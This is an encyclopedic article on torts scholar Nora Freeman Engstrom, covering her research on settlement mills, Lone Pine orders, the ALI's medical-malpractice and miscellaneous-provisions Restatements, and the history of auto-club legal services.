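# Nora Freeman Engstrom: Torts Scholar and Reformer of the Legal Profession

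## Education, early career and the study of settlement mills

Nora Freeman Engstrom is an American legal scholar who writes about torts and legal ethics. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can sue for money.) She is the Ernest W. McFarland Professor of Law at Stanford Law School, its associate dean for strategy, and a co-director of its Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession. She mostly studies whether ordinary people with a legal claim or problem find a lawyer, what the lawyer does for them, and what they end up with. She began by studying high-volume injury law firms, then moved to court procedure and tort doctrine, the rules that reserve legal work for lawyers, and legal technology, including AI. She wrote much of the later work with David Freeman Engstrom, her husband and Stanford colleague.

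### Career

Engstrom's father taught law at the University of South Carolina and called it the best job in the world. She graduated from Dartmouth College in 1997, worked on terrorism and national security at the US Department of Justice, and earned her law degree from Stanford in 2002. She then clerked for two federal judges in Washington, Henry H. Kennedy Jr. on the trial court and then Merrick B. Garland on the court of appeals. She had always meant to teach, but she said in Stanford Law School's *Nora Freeman Engstrom ’02* that she had not yet found a research agenda she wanted to pursue long term. So she went into practice as an associate at the firm now known as WilmerHale.

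In 2004, while visiting her parents in South Carolina and watching the World Series, Engstrom repeatedly saw a law firm's advertisement in which a lawyer urged injured people to bring him their cases for a quick settlement. She wondered how a local firm could earn enough to buy airtime during the World Series. She first thought of profiling the firm, but soon decided that it belonged to a type of practice that scholars had barely studied. She left WilmerHale for a research post at Georgetown University Law Center to study that type of practice.

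Stanford hired both Engstroms as assistant professors in 2009. According to her official Stanford Law School biography, *Nora Freeman Engstrom*, she was associate dean for curriculum from 2016 to 2018, before her current deanship. In 2025 she received the William L. Prosser Award, a lifetime honor for work on tort law.

### How an injury claim gets paid

Suppose one driver rear-ends another car and the second driver hurts her neck. She has a tort claim against the first driver, but that driver's insurer will normally pay. An adjuster, who works for the insurer, looks at her medical bills and makes an offer. If the two sides agree on a figure, she signs away her claim in exchange for the money. This agreement is called a settlement. Most claims settle, often before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

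An accident victim who hires a lawyer will almost certainly pay a contingency fee, usually about a third of whatever she recovers and nothing if she recovers nothing. This lets people without savings hire a lawyer. But a third of the likely recovery has to cover the lawyer's work, and for an ordinary car crash it often won't. In 2005 the median jury award in an automobile case was about $17,000, and a 33% fee on that is roughly $5,600. If preparing and trying the case took a hundred hours (a hypothetical but reasonable figure), the lawyer would earn $56 an hour before office expenses, and would earn no fee from the cases she lost.

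Many lawyers therefore turn small cases away. When Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, who study the plaintiffs' bar, asked Texas injury lawyers about a simple car wreck with clear fault, adequate insurance and $3,000 of soft-tissue injury (sprains, strains, whiplash), 59.2% said they would refuse the case.

Small claims can be profitable for a lawyer who settles them quickly without going to court. Herbert Kritzer, who has studied contingency-fee practice in Wisconsin, found that even the highest-volume lawyers there averaged twenty-five hours per case. At that pace, a $1,667 fee on a $5,000 settlement would be worth $67 an hour. A staff manual at one Louisiana firm that Engstrom studied put most automobile cases at four to six hours. At five hours, the same fee would be worth $333 an hour. A firm that works this fast can live on small claims if it gets a great many of them, which it does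 by advertising on television. The Supreme Court opened the way for such advertising in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), which struck down bans on lawyer advertising.

### What a settlement mill is

Engstrom calls these firms "settlement mills", a term she introduced to legal scholarship in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* in 2009. In *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, Engstrom (2011) describes the firms in more detail. They get most of their clients from advertisements and accept nearly everyone who calls. A typical injury lawyer has sixty or seventy open files, while a settlement-mill lawyer, or the non-lawyer doing the same job, has 200 to 300. Clients may first meet a lawyer when they collect the check, or may never meet one. The firms do little legal research, rarely file lawsuits, and go to trial even less often. Stephen McConnell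 (2010), who summarized the 2009 article from the defense side on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, gives their trial rate as about 0.5%, against 2.8% for traffic-accident cases generally.

Her main case studies are two firms. Joe Weiss of San Antonio employed a little over half a dozen lawyers and about thirty other staff, and one of his former lawyers guessed that the firm settled 8,000 to 10,000 cases a year. The office had no law library, and a lawyer's desk held a pen, a notepad and an adding machine. Weiss, who had practiced for about twenty years, testified in 1996 that he had never tried a case to a jury. Jim Rogers, who appeared regularly on late-night television in the San Francisco Bay Area, had about 1,500 open cases, three lawyers and five paralegals, and the paralegals often did the negotiating.

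Engstrom based this account on court records, bar disciplinary files and interviews with people who worked or had worked at such firms. Both the files and the interviews tend to make the firms look bad. A firm has a disciplinary file because something went wrong, and of her two main subjects, Weiss was disbarred and Rogers resigned from the bar with charges pending. Former employees may have grievances, and in 2007 and 2008 some were recalling jobs they had held more than a decade earlier. Rogers acknowledged going years without a trial, but one of his former lawyers remembered five to ten a year. Engstrom says that her sample is not random and that she can't be sure how far it generalizes.

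The evidence is good, I'd-say-so or not, on one thing: how such a firm operates.

People from firms in Texas, California, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana described much the same routines, and some of the detail comes from sworn testimony. This evidence can't establish how many such firms exist, what share of claims they handle, or how much an average client loses by hiring one. Measuring that loss would require comparing similar injuries handled by different kinds of firm, which is difficult because most settlements are private. Engstrom points to a finding by the research organization RAND that automobile lawsuits declined between 1975 and 1985 because claims were "being settled elsewhere". She suggests that settlement mills were handling those claims, which is plausible but remains an inference.

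### Going rates

In the standard account of settlement, the two sides bargain in the shadow of trial. Each estimates what a jury would award and how likely the plaintiff is to win, allows for the cost of a trial, and settles near the resulting figure. If a claim would bring $20,000 if it succeeded at trial and has a 50% chance of success, it should settle for around $10,000.

Engstrom's main theoretical claim in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice* is that settlement mill negotiators and insurance adjusters, who expect no trial, instead look to past settlements. When she asked a South Carolina lawyer how his firm valued a case, he answered, "What I've settled 'em for before." Over hundreds of claims, the two sides arrive at a going rate for each type of injury, which depends far more on the injury than on who caused the crash.

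At the Rogers firm, the rate was a multiple of the medical bills. Negotiators often opened by demanding five times the client's expenses. One lawyer there considered twice the medical bills plus lost wages a good result, and three times "a home run". Suppose a client had $2,000 in medical bills and $500 in lost wages. The firm demands $10,000 or more and settles for $4,500. After a one-third fee of $1,500 and the medical bills, the client keeps $1,000, half of which replaces her lost wages. A better negotiator might settle her claim for $6,500, but in neither case would anyone have considered how a jury would see her.

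The sociologist of law Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, who litigate constantly, from one-shotters, such as crash victims, who litigate once. A lawyer is supposed to make up for the client's inexperience. A settlement mill is a repeat player too, but it will need the same adjuster's goodwill on future claims. A Rogers negotiator told Engstrom about a claim on which the legal deadline had passed two days earlier. He asked an adjuster he knew well to backdate the settlement as a favor, and the adjuster did.

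### Who does well and who does badly

That client got paid despite having no enforceable claim left. The case is an extreme example of Engstrom's general finding that people with small or doubtful claims do well at these firms, partly because lawsuits are expensive to defend. RAND put an insurer's average cost of defending an automobile suit at $4,900 in 1985, or about $9,900 in 2011 dollars. Paying $5,000 to settle a claim is therefore cheaper than fighting it in court, even when the insurer might well win. Clients also get their money fast, usually within two to eight months of the accident.

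The same routine works against clients with serious injuries, who a former Weiss lawyer said "get the short end of the stick". Serious injuries take time to assess, and a fast settlement sets the amount before anyone knows how well the client will recover. Some firms set monthly quotas or paid negotiators out of the fees they brought in, so a negotiator who held out for more on one file fell behind on the others. Adjusters also knew which lawyers never went to trial. One former negotiator recalled that when she protested a low offer, the adjuster would ask what she was going to do about it.

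Settlement mills could hand their big cases to trial lawyers, and some did. But the referring firm usually gives up half the fee or more, and several of Engstrom's sources said their employers preferred to settle and keep it all. In a malpractice suit against the Rogers firm, a California judge concluded that a reasonable jury would have awarded one client $300,200 more than the client's settlement, though the court withdrew its decision three months later.

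The size of the typical shortfall is unknown. Older studies show that claimants recovered more when they filed suit, but lawyers may file in the stronger cases, and Engstrom treats the link as only a correlation. The argument from bargaining power is more convincing than the statistics.

It also helps explain why insurers accept the arrangement. According to McConnell's summary of the 2009 article, the firms bundle cases that insurers fear with weak ones, and the bundle is cheap and predictable for the insurer. If that's right, the seriously injured are in effect paying for the generous treatment of everyone else.

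### An accidental no-fault system

In the 2011 article, Engstrom compared settlement mills with no-fault insurance, which pays crash victims for their losses, usually through their own insurer, regardless of who caused the crash. Reformers had wanted no-fault for most of a century because tort claims are slow, expensive and erratic. No US state had adopted a pure version, and California's voters rejected no-fault proposals in 1988 and 1996. Yet settlement mills, private firms nominally practicing tort law, were delivering quick, cheap and fairly uniform payments to people who might otherwise have got nothing.

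Settlement mills did worse than no-fault on fraud. When a settlement is a multiple of the medical bills, every unnecessary visit to a chiropractor raises its value. A former Rogers lawyer gave the example of a $1,500 case that becomes a $3,500 case after some treatment. *Shining a light on shady personal-injury claims* (Engstrom, 2015) made the same point to insurance-fraud specialists. Among claimants whose worst injury was a sprain or strain, those with lawyers reported average economic losses of $7,229, against $2,436 for those without. Not all of that gap is padding, since a lawyer may also encourage people to get treatment they need and to document it properly.

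Her more serious complaint was that the clients didn't know what they were buying. Weiss's best-known advertisement, as a former employee described it (Engstrom could not find a copy), showed a small stack of bills for what other firms would get you and a gigantic one for what Weiss would. Clients also paid full price. All twelve firms she had studied charged fees that rose in steps, and most started at a third or more and went up as soon as the firm filed suit. This gives the client, as well as the firm, a reason to settle early. For example, if the offer is $6,000, a client paying one-third keeps $4,000. If filing suit raises the fee to 40%, the client needs $6,667 to keep the same amount.

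Some firms had non-lawyers negotiate settlements, a practice courts treat as illegal. Engstrom objected that clients paid a lawyer's fee for this work, often without knowing who did it, and that nobody regulated the non-lawyers doing it. But she doubted that a routine claim needed a lawyer, and the adjusters on the other side weren't lawyers either.

### The disclosure proposal

Engstrom wanted clients to be able to tell settlement mills apart from other firms, but she did not want to shut the mills down. She took her model from a court rule covering part of New York City. Since 1957, the rule has required injury lawyers on contingency fees to file a confidential "closing statement" at the end of each case, recording what the client recovered and what the lawyer took.

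She proposed that every state require such statements and publish the data online without the parties' names. Each statement would also give the type of case, the client's economic loss, whether the lawyer filed suit, and how long the claim took. Clients and insurers would receive copies so that they could correct errors, and lawyers who filed false statements would face penalties. Someone with a broken back could then look for firms that win large sums relative to their clients' losses, while someone with a sore neck who needs money soon could look for firms that resolve claims quickly.

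Publishing scores encourages gaming, as when some providers avoided the sickest patients after New York and Pennsylvania began to publish results for heart surgeons. Engstrom replies that screening is useful in injury law because a lawyer who turns away baseless claims spares everyone the expense, although she grants that some worthwhile long shots would suffer. Her reply is fair but incomplete, because people with doubtful claims are among those the mills now serve best, and they would be the first to lose their lawyers. She also concedes in a footnote that the system might collapse if insurers tolerate it only because it settles serious injury claims at a discount, since disclosure would send seriously injured clients elsewhere.

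Scott Hershovitz (2013), who teaches torts, raised a different doubt in *Late-Night Law Firms*, a review for the legal-scholarship site *Jotwell*. He suspected that clients able to find and interpret such data might already be able to find a better lawyer. Engstrom had anticipated this, and expected newspapers, charities and lawyer-rating websites to digest the numbers for people. Her most encouraging evidence was a study of school choice in North Carolina, in which even poor parents chose better schools once they had simple test-score data. But the researchers in that study gave parents the scores directly. A website that people have to look for is a weaker intervention, so Hershovitz seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

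Hershovitz was warmer about the firms themselves. He defends a view of tort law as corrective justice, in which the victim calls the wrongdoer to account, and settlement mills don't do that. But he thought a minor car accident was hardly an indignity that demands an accounting, and that the victim mostly wants compensation. If these firms had created a no-fault scheme for small crashes, then "bully for them", so long as clients understood the service.

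He also expected public closing statements to be useful to researchers, whether or not they helped clients, and research using New York's confidential statements supports him. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017) used them to show that a larger share of claims settled than earlier estimates had suggested. It also found little difference between settlements and court awards after adjusting for the risk of losing at trial, so settling is not in itself a bad bargain. But that finding is an average across all kinds of contingency-fee lawyers, and a firm that insurers know will never sue could still settle for much less.

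Engstrom returned to the proposal fifteen years later. In *Competition and Contingency Fees*, Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026) examined the websites of 500 injury lawyers and found that only 22 (4.4%) gave any information about the usual fee. They argue that injury lawyers compete hard for clients but not on price. The standard percentage has barely moved, and good and bad lawyers charge about the same. Clients give little thought to the fee because it is uncertain, far in the future, and taken out of a check instead of a bank account.

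Engstrom and Holland-Stergar do not conclude from this that injury lawyers earn too much. On average, injury lawyers do not fare much better than lawyers who bill by the hour. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar therefore oppose the fee caps that campaigners have recently sought in California, Colorado and Nevada. Lawyers facing lower fees turn away more cases, including good ones, and they expect this to harm mostly people who are already disadvantaged. They recommend public closing statements instead. The website survey is strong evidence that clients lack price information when they choose a lawyer, but Hershovitz's question of whether clients would use that information remains open.

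## Court procedure, tort law and the Restatement

Engstrom's work on procedure deals with claims filed by the thousand, such as those against a drug maker or the operator of a leaking landfill, and with the shortcuts judges use to handle them. Her *Yale Law Journal* article *The Lessons of Lone Pine* (2019) examines one such shortcut, the Lone Pine order, which requires plaintiffs to produce evidence for their claims early. Judges often issue these orders before full discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and information.

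### What the orders demand

The name comes from the Lone Pine landfill in New Jersey. In 1985 six families, three individuals and a company sued 464 defendants, alleging that chemical waste from the landfill had polluted the local water, made people ill and lowered property values. The case stalled. Then the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the contamination had not spread beyond the landfill and its immediate surroundings. One plaintiff's home was twenty miles away. The judge, William Wichmann, ordered each plaintiff to file the facts of their exposure and reports from doctors or other experts linking it to their illness. The plaintiffs sent in a list of ailments such as allergies and itching, with no medical records. Wichmann dismissed the case in November 1986.

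Other judges took up the idea. In a typical order, the judge sets a date by which each plaintiff must show that she was exposed to the defendant's product or pollutant, that she has a real injury, and that the exposure caused it. Showing causation usually takes a report from a paid medical expert. A plaintiff who misses the date, or files too little evidence, can lose her claim for good.

Many of these orders come from multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which a panel of judges sends similar cases from federal courts around the country to a single judge, who handles everything before trial. MDLs made up about 1% of pending federal civil cases in 1991 and 37% by the time Engstrom wrote. A judge with several thousand lawsuits can't look closely at each, and some will be baseless. In litigation over silica dust, the judge concluded that the diagnoses behind roughly ten thousand claims had been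 "manufactured for money". In litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, one of the plaintiffs' own lead lawyers said that a couple of thousand of the roughly 48,000 claimants could not produce a record of taking the drug.

Engstrom accepts that groundless litigation is a real problem, though she thinks it is confined to a few areas. In a 2005 survey, 85% of federal trial judges called it a small problem or no problem at all. The two exceptions she identifies are mass torts and the minor car-crash claims that settlement mills rely on. In both, she argues, injuries are hard to verify, their causes are open to dispute, defendants lack the time or incentive to check each claim, and unusually many people make claims. The contingency fee also stops screening out weak cases. Injury lawyers ordinarily turn these away because they must pay for them if they fail. In a mass tort, once a few lead lawyers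 are doing the shared work, another client costs a lawyer almost nothing and may bring in a fee.

It follows that not every disaster calls for special screening. After a plane crash, the passenger list normally shows who was on board.

### The evidence and the objections

Nobody keeps an official count of Lone Pine orders, and many are unpublished. Engstrom found 97 in state and federal courts. She and Amos Espeland coded orders by hand for a companion study, *Lone Pine Orders* (2020). About three-quarters of the orders they analyzed required at least some plaintiffs to supply expert evidence on what had caused their injury. Judges issued 38% of them before discovery and roughly a quarter at the end of the litigation, often after the lead lawyers had negotiated a settlement. Stanford Law School now hosts a public database with dozens of orders that were previously unavailable, and invites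 lawyers to send in more. The collection is good evidence of what judges write in these orders, but it can't show how often judges issue them because nobody knows how many cases could have had one.

Engstrom first objects that the practice varies too much from judge to judge. Courts have issued Lone Pine orders in cases with 1,600 plaintiffs, with fifteen, and with one. A federal appeals court has called them "routine", while some trial judges call them extraordinary. A Texas appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to refuse one, and Colorado's supreme court held that the state's rules don't allow them.

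She also objects that the orders let judges get around the ordinary rules for ending a case early. A defendant who wants to win before trial normally asks for summary judgment. He must first show that there is no real dispute about the facts, the plaintiff usually gets discovery before she has to answer, and an appeals court reviews the ruling afresh. Under a Lone Pine order, the plaintiff must present evidence first, perhaps before she has seen any of the defendant's documents, and an appeals court reverses only if the trial judge abused his discretion.

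In response, defendants can cite *Acuna v. Brown & Root* (2000), in which a federal appeals court said that such orders essentially require information plaintiffs should have had before they sued. Engstrom replies that the federal rules require less, since a lawyer may plead a fact that is likely to find support in discovery. Her reading of the rule is better, but the court's point still holds for the simplest facts. A plaintiff suing over Vioxx shouldn't need Merck's files to establish that she took the drug.

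Her last objection concerns causation. Suppose that in a given year 10 of every 1,000 people who don't take a drug have a heart attack, and 15 of every 1,000 similar people who do. The drug accounts for five of the fifteen, so the chance that it caused any particular user's heart attack is one in three. A plaintiff has to show that the drug more likely than not caused her injury, so all fifteen would lose, including the five the drug harmed. If the figure for users were 25, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 could win, including ten who would have had heart attacks anyway. Except for a few diseases that point to a single cause, an expert can usually only estimate this kind of probability, however much the plaintiff pays for the report.

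This was the situation in the Vioxx litigation. A Food and Drug Administration scientist estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and similar events in the United States, but no expert could reliably say whose. Merck settled for $4.85 billion. Claimants had to prove a qualifying injury and sufficient use of the drug, and 33,075 of 48,362 did. Their payments then rose or fell with factors such as smoking and family history. Engstrom thinks this rough, graduated justice suits the science better than a yes-or-no test. Her complaint is partly with tort law itself, since a plaintiff who got to trial would face the same yes-or-no question, but the order forces that question early, before the parties have had a chance to bargain around it.

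### Limits, and two replies

Engstrom would still allow the orders, but only when the ordinary procedures are unavailable or plainly inadequate, and only when there is substantial evidence against some plaintiffs' claims or some plaintiffs have inexcusably neglected their case. For routine screening she prefers the plaintiff fact sheet, a standard form that requires no expert. Each plaintiff gives basic facts about herself and her injury and usually lets the defendant collect her medical records. Judges were already using fact sheets in 81% of recent product-liability MDLs with more than a hundred cases.

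Elizabeth Chamblee Burch, who studies mass litigation, thought this did not go far enough. In her published reply, *Nudges and Norms in Multidistrict Litigation* (2019), she examined 34 product-liability MDLs that had ended in settlements. Judges issued Lone Pine orders in 16 of them, and in 15 of those the order came after the first settlement. An order that late does little to screen out weak claims, because someone with a weak claim would have taken the settlement. It mostly pressures those who refused. In the litigation over the blood thinner Pradaxa, those plaintiffs had a little over two months to produce an expert report on causation. Some had probably lost their lawyers by then, since these settlements often require a lawyer to drop any client who refuses.

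Burch would therefore rule the orders out in MDLs and let plaintiffs who refuse to settle finish discovery and return to their home courts for trial. In practice the two scholars mostly agree. Engstrom had warned about the same pressure, and she says that refusing to settle should never be grounds for an order. They differ more over fact sheets, which Burch says have grown longer and bypass the normal discovery rules. Hardly anyone has measured whether fact sheets work.

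Defense lawyers reply that the orders weed out people who have no claim. One called them "salvation" from crowds of meritless plaintiffs waiting for a settlement check. Lisa Baird, whose posts appear under Drug & Device Law's *Lone Pine* heading, more mildly describes an order for "some evidence" that plaintiffs took or were exposed to the product they are suing over. That requirement is hard to object to, and a fact sheet would satisfy it. The main dispute is over the expert report. A plaintiff who can't afford an expert will miss the deadline, and so will one who never took the drug, so the mass dismissals that defendants can cite don't prove that the orders work.

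Engstrom saw the same drift in trial time limits, which she examined in *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits* (2018). A judge first capped the length of a civil trial in 1977, in an antitrust case with about 30,000 factual allegations, and judges now limit trial time in ordinary cases and even criminal trials. In a favorable review, *The Forest, the Trees, and Lone Pine Orders*, Steinman (2020) singled out the wider worry that procedure made up case by case can escape the checks that normally restrain judges.

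### The American Law Institute

Engstrom has also spent years working on Restatements, a much slower way of making legal rules. They are the best-known work of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, founded in 1923, that drafts influential statements of US law. A Restatement sets out the common law of a field, meaning the law judges have built up through their decisions, as a series of rules with commentary. Courts may adopt it but don't have to.

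Each project has one or more reporters, usually law professors, who write the text. Advisers, including judges, practicing lawyers and academics, comment on the drafts, as do ALI members who volunteer. According to Jenkins Law Library's guide to the process, the revised draft goes to the ALI's Council and then to the whole membership, and it may go through many versions on the way. The members vote at an annual meeting. An approved draft represents the ALI's position until the official text is published.

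The American Law Institute (ALI) finished its second Restatement of Torts in 1979 and has been replacing it in pieces. According to Green (2024), the early volumes of the third Restatement appeared "willy-nilly" until a 2007 meeting in Austin produced a commitment to restate all of tort law. Many topics still belonged to no volume, and in January 2019 the ALI opened a project for them, first called Concluding Provisions and now Miscellaneous Provisions. Its reporters were Engstrom and Michael Green, then a professor at Wake Forest and now at Washington University in St. Louis, together with William Powers of the University of Texas until he died later that year. The ALI's members approved the project in May 2025 (American Law Institute, *Torts: Miscellaneous Provisions Is Approved*, 2025).

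The contents range from an employer's liability for its workers to the destruction of evidence and interference with the right to vote. Some provisions do more than tidy up existing law. For example, the text the American Law Institute approved rejects the "firefighter's rule", which generally stops firefighters from suing the person whose carelessness started the fire. The section on medical monitoring was more contentious. It covers claims for the cost of regular tests by people who have been exposed to a toxic substance but are not yet ill. While the section was before the Council, the American Tort Reform Association's *American Law Institute Risks Overstepping Boundaries with Proposed Restatements* objected that tort law has traditionally required an injury. By the association's count, about a third of states allow such claims, at least as many reject them, and the rest are unclear.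 Because of this split, any rule the reporters chose would go against a large group of courts.

Medical malpractice was at first part of the same project. Mark Hall of Wake Forest points out in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that earlier Restatements had covered it in a single section on professionals generally, while the ALI's Restatement on lawyers gave legal malpractice eleven sections. Hall joined Engstrom and Green as a reporter, and from 2023 the three produced a separate volume of fifteen sections. The members approved it in May 2024, according to the American Law Institute's *Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved* (2024). Stanford Law School's *SLS’s Nora Freeman Engstrom Co-Leads ALI’s Medical Malpractice Restatement of Torts* reports more than a dozen drafts over five years, with comments from 57 advisers and liaisons and a consultative group of 121 members.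 The American Law Institute lists participants from the plaintiff and defense sides, the American Medical Association and the American College of Surgeons.

Engstrom is an adviser, not a reporter, on two more projects, one on civil liability for AI and the other on tort remedies. The ALI approved the remedies project in May 2026 after seven years of work, according to *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts"* (2026). The ALI gave her its R. Ammi Cutter Reporter's Chair in 2022. She received the Prosser Award in 2025, and Stanford Law School believes she was the youngest winner since the award began in 1973.

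### When customary medicine is negligent

The medical volume's most discussed rule is its definition of the standard of care, the level of skill a doctor must meet to avoid being negligent. In most injury cases, following the custom of the trade counts in a defendant's favor, but he can still lose. Peters (2024), a law professor who advised the drafters, quotes Judge Learned Hand's reason: "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind what was available. Doctors were under the same rule in 1900. Peters writes that their legal privileges grew as their social standing rose, and custom became the test itself, so a doctor who followed it was not negligent.

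The reporters and the ALI chose a different test. Section 5 of the approved draft, as quoted in *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025), requires a doctor to show the skill, knowledge and care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in a comparable situation. The profession still sets the standard, so a jury can't simply apply its own idea of good medicine. But what doctors regard as competent may differ from what most of them do. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, reads the text as letting juries override customary practice in some cases, when it falls short of contemporary standards.

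An emergency doctor might send home a patient with a certain kind of chest pain after one blood test, as most of her colleagues do, although good studies and the leading guideline call for two. If the patient has a heart attack that night, the doctor wins under the custom rule by showing that her colleagues would have done the same. Under the new text, she can still present that evidence, and it may well persuade the jury, but the patient can answer with the studies, the guideline, and experts who say that competent doctors had stopped relying on a single test.

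Some of the published reaction to the new rule has been warm. Markus, summarizing the *JAMA* article for a medical audience, welcomed it as a move toward evidence-based medicine and "practicing medicine with less fear". The reasoning is that doctors order needless tests because other doctors do and because they are afraid of being sued. The rule would better protect doctors who skip such tests on good evidence, but it would give less protection to those who stick to outdated habits.

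The argument for the old rule is that it is more predictable. A doctor can find out what her colleagues do more easily than she can guess which common practice a jury will later call out of date, and jurors are poorly placed to settle a scientific dispute. Guidelines help only if they are sound, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes that the Restatement endorses evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how to deal with their uneven quality. This seems to be the new rule's weakest point, since each side in a lawsuit may present its own guideline. The wording also set off a debate within the ALI, in which Peters took part.

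The new standard raises the same question as the fight over medical monitoring, which is whether the ALI should only describe the law or also try to improve it. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and lawyer who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, told Medical Economics (2025) that a Restatement lays out what the law is but can also adjust it where the ALI thinks it could be better. People who want the ALI to stick to description will object to the new standard for that reason. The Restatement also goes further than some states on informed consent. Some states base the duty to disclose on what a patient would want to know, and others on what doctors normally disclose. Under either approach, Stier and Robinette (2024) report, the Restatement requires providers to disclose information that they know the patient reasonably wants.

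None of this binds a court until the court adopts it, and states may do so slowly or in part. The American Law Institute has since announced that the finished volume is available. The US Supreme Court has already cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, as The ALI Adviser's *Torts: Medical Malpractice* page notes. That was a free-speech case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, so the citation is of little help in predicting how state courts will treat Section 5.

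### Tort law and safety

Engstrom is studying how tort law makes people safer. The usual explanation is that companies take care to avoid paying damages. According to Stanford Law School, she is examining two other ways, which she calls tort law's "information-forcing function" and its "injunctive effect". The first phrase points to the information that lawsuits uncover. Discovery can reveal what a manufacturer knew about a danger, and regulators, doctors and customers can then act on it. The second suggests that a suit for money can lead a defendant to change its conduct, much as an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) would. If lawsuits work in these ways, a quick settlement or a dismissal before discovery has a downside for the public as well as for the plaintiff, because the documents stay in the company's files.

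She is also writing about "wrongdoer plaintiff" doctrines with Robert Rabin, a Stanford colleague and co-author of her torts casebook. These doctrines concern whether people who were hurt while doing something wrong, such as a burglar injured by a trap, should lose their claims because of their misconduct.

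## The Rhode Center and the lawyers' monopoly

Settlement mills, Lone Pine orders and the malpractice Restatement all affect people who have made a claim, usually through a lawyer. Many Americans with a legal problem never make a claim. Engstrom studies why at the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession, a Stanford research center that she directs with David Freeman Engstrom.

Deborah Rhode, a Stanford scholar of legal ethics, founded the center in 2008. She died in January 2021, and that March Stanford Law School appointed the Engstroms to succeed her. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Center on the Legal Profession Renamed after Founder* (2022), her estate helped endow the center, which took her name in May 2022. Its staff and students study the regulation of legal services, technology in law and the courts, client and consumer protection, and legal education.

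The center has worked, for example, with the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country. Carolyn Kuhl, a former presiding judge there, helped the center's researchers study more than 250,000 of the court's case filings. She also wrote a chapter, in a book the Engstroms edited, about the court's efforts to help people without lawyers. The court has offered classes for people in family cases, online dispute resolution, and a chatbot called "Gina the Traffic Avatar" that explains the options for paying or fighting a ticket. The court must not take sides when it gives such help, because it will also decide the case.

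### Who may give legal help

Engstrom and Engstrom (2025) compile evidence on how many people go without legal help in *Envisioning the Future of Legal Services*. As many as half of American households have a significant civil legal problem at any time, such as an eviction, unpaid wages or a denied insurance claim, and most do nothing about it. State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in roughly three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer. Many people who are sued never respond and lose by default.

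Free legal work can't close a gap this large. Legal aid organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away half of the requests they receive. The Engstroms cite an estimate that American lawyers would each have to increase their unpaid work from about thirty hours a year to more than nine hundred, close to half a working year, to give some help to every household that needs it. But many of these problems call for an hour's advice or help with a form, and the Engstroms ask whether the person giving it needs a law degree.

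In most states the answer is yes, because of two sets of rules. Unauthorized practice of law (UPL) rules bar anyone but a licensed lawyer from giving legal advice or representing clients. They also cover drafting documents, settling claims and sometimes filling in forms, and their limits are unclear. A paralegal who has seen hundreds of eviction cases generally can't tell a tenant which defense to raise unless a lawyer supervises her.

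Rule 5.4 restricts lawyers themselves. It is one of the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, and state supreme courts adopt their own versions. The rule bars a lawyer from practicing in a for-profit firm if a nonlawyer owns any part of it, serves as a director or officer, or can direct the lawyer's professional judgment. A chain of tax preparers therefore can't hire lawyers to write wills for its customers. Nonprofits and government offices may employ lawyers to help the public, and any company may employ them to advise the company itself.

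### What the auto clubs did

In the 1920s, a driver could get a lawyer from an automobile club. In a 2024 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis*, Engstrom and James Stone reconstruct these services from thousands of pages of court files, club magazines and bar journals. Stone had graduated from Stanford Law School the year before the article was published.

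The American Automobile Association (AAA) had about 1,100 affiliated clubs. Members typically paid around $10 a year, roughly $170 today, for towing, maps and, in most clubs, free legal help. Someone stopped for speeding could call a club lawyer and ask whether to contest the fine. Some clubs gave only advice, and others defended members only against minor charges, but many took any driving-related case, up to manslaughter. After a collision, the club might write to the other driver, negotiate a payment or sue.

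The Chicago Motor Club had 65,000 members, nine staff lawyers and about sixty-five outside lawyers paid by the case. In 1931 it defended members against 3,459 criminal charges and handled 8,640 claims for property damage. The average claim was for $12.39, or about $280 today, too little to interest most lawyers in private practice.

Clubs also brought cases to help motorists generally. In one town, the mayor, the prosecutor and the police ran a speed trap and shared the fines. The mayor also sat as the judge, and earned more from a conviction than from an acquittal. A club lawyer appealed a member's case on that ground, and the publicity led the state legislature to abolish speed traps.

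Members paid before they knew whether they would need a lawyer, so the clubs were selling a kind of legal insurance. Legal insurance is usually a hard business because people can put off a will and a divorce, buy a year's cover and then do both. The clubs were less exposed to this problem because people can't put off a car crash.

The quality of the service is harder to judge. In 1933 eight lawyers at the Automobile Club of Southern California handled 43,326 matters, more than 5,400 each, or about twenty every working day. That pace is reminiscent of the settlement mills, and unless other staff did much of the work, most members can have had only a few minutes of a lawyer's time. The service was also not open to everyone, since the Chicago club's bylaws limited membership to white people.

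### How the bar shut them down

Until the late 1920s, rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) mostly affected people without a law license. In 1928 the ABA adopted Canon 35, an ethics rule that barred any "lay agency" from controlling or exploiting a lawyer's services by coming between lawyer and client. Bar associations then argued that a club practiced law without a license when it employed licensed lawyers to help its members. They reasoned that a corporation couldn't pass the bar exam, so it couldn't practice law through employees who had.

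The Chicago Bar Association wrote an exception for auto clubs into its ethics code in 1928. Three years later it deleted the exception and sued the Chicago Motor Club. The club replied that its lawyers decided for themselves how to handle each case, and that members with $12 claims had nowhere else to go. The bar offered no evidence that any member had suffered. A court-appointed commissioner found that the club's services were valuable and its lawyers independent, but that the club was still practicing law. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed in 1935.

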